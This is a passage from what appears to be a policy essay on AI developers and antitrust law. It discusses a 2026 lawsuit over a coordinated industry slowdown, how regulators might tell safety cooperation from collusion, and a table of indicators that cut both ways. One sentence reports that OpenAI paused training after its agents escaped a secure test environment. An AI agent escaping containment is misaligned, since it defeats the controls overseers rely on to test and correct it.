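The proportionate response was a prompt hearing before the wider penalties took effect and a demand from Congress for the evidence of sabotage. The department could meanwhile have changed suppliers, which by the test of who gains is much safer than compelling Anthropic to provide an unrestricted model. But changing suppliers does not protect the public from the two disputed uses, because the department needs only one supplier willing to allow them. Congress could decide by law whether the military may use AI for either purpose, so that neither a company nor the president decides alone.

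### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of more capable models. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

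Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government mediate between the companies or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety.

Some proposals needed more cooperation than others. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also hoped that leading companies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate enormous power with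 Anthropic.

### Telling safety cooperation from collusion

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but lets them reach similar decisions separately. The public history fits both an agreement and separate decisions. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that AI company employees had already asked in July for a slowdown plan, so the leaders had reasons to speak that did not depend on a private deal. But *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported a growing view that no company could risk slowing down alone. If so, each would slow down only when it expected the others to, which would also give the companies a reason to make an agreement.

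A company that gives up revenue to slow down may sincerely fear its own technology, but courts can also treat a sacrifice that would make no sense for a company acting alone as evidence of an agreement. The lost revenue therefore doesn't settle the question either, and a host would do better to ask four questions about the arrangement itself.

- **What do the companies share or limit?** Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and information sharing could reduce catastrophic risks. Exchanging prices or dividing up customers has no such benefit. A limit on progress is harder to classify, because it restricts what customers pay for in order to make it safer.
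- **Does the limit apply inside the companies?** If four companies delay releases by 60 days but keep training, their private lead over the public grows by 60 days of progress. If they pause training too, it need not grow. Only the first arrangement clearly increases exclusive access.
- **Who can check it?** Outside evaluators could confirm whether training had really slowed. They could also see whether executives had exempted a model for their own use.
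- **What would end it?** Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training after its agents escaped a secure test environment. A pause like that has a specific cause, and the company can say what it must fix. Several companies stopping for the same period without an incident would have more to explain.

A reasonable threshold would be met when companies controlling most of the leading models adopt a shared limit on development or release. The statements of 12 September did not meet it. The leaders agreed on an aim, but the reported commitments concerned evaluators, and the public replies set no shared speed or dates. A host should have recorded the event and asked the companies what they had discussed in private, without issuing a warning. The lawsuit had not settled whether there was an agreement, so the host should have recorded that as unknown.

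Warning too readily could do harm here by discouraging cooperation between developers. Just Security argues that antitrust uncertainty already discourages American developers from working together to stop others copying their models' capabilities. CEI, a free-market think tank, cites antitrust experts who think even the Project Glasswing coalition risks breaking antitrust law.

Clearer rules would be a more proportionate response than a ban on such talks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are revising their guidance on cooperation between competitors, which they last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Mercatus Center wants the new guidance to clearly separate harmful coordination from useful kinds such as safety testing. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools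 they need. The agencies could approve a written list of safety topics for a fixed period, with an independent observer at the meetings and a published record. A broad exemption would be riskier, since it could let the four companies coordinate against smaller rivals.

### Readings that need more context

Several of the indicators in these cases could move in the same direction for opposite reasons.

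| Reading | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company delays a model's release | Defenders need time to fix software | Executives want to keep an advantage | Conditions for ending the delay, and independently checked access logs |
| Only selected partners can use a capability | Independent institutions can check the developer | The partners depend on the developer | Who chooses the partners and who can remove them |
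| A supplier restricts military use | It declines work it considers unsafe, and others can replace it | It can overrule the government during an operation | Time needed to replace it, and any remote control |
| A government penalises a supplier | It has evidence of sabotage | It is punishing criticism or refusal | Evidence that a court has tested |
| Rivals slow down together | They share a safety concern | They want to protect profits or exclude others | Private communications, outside checks and an end date |

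Motive is usually the hardest of these facts to establish. The Department of War case is an exception because officials explained themselves in public and a court obtained further records, but the ruling came six months after the penalties. A host can ask about oversight and duration on the first day. Anthropic gave no end date for its restriction on hacking ability, and the department's designation was permanent. In both cases, the host could have asked who would review the measure and when, then published the answer or the refusal to answer beside the reading.
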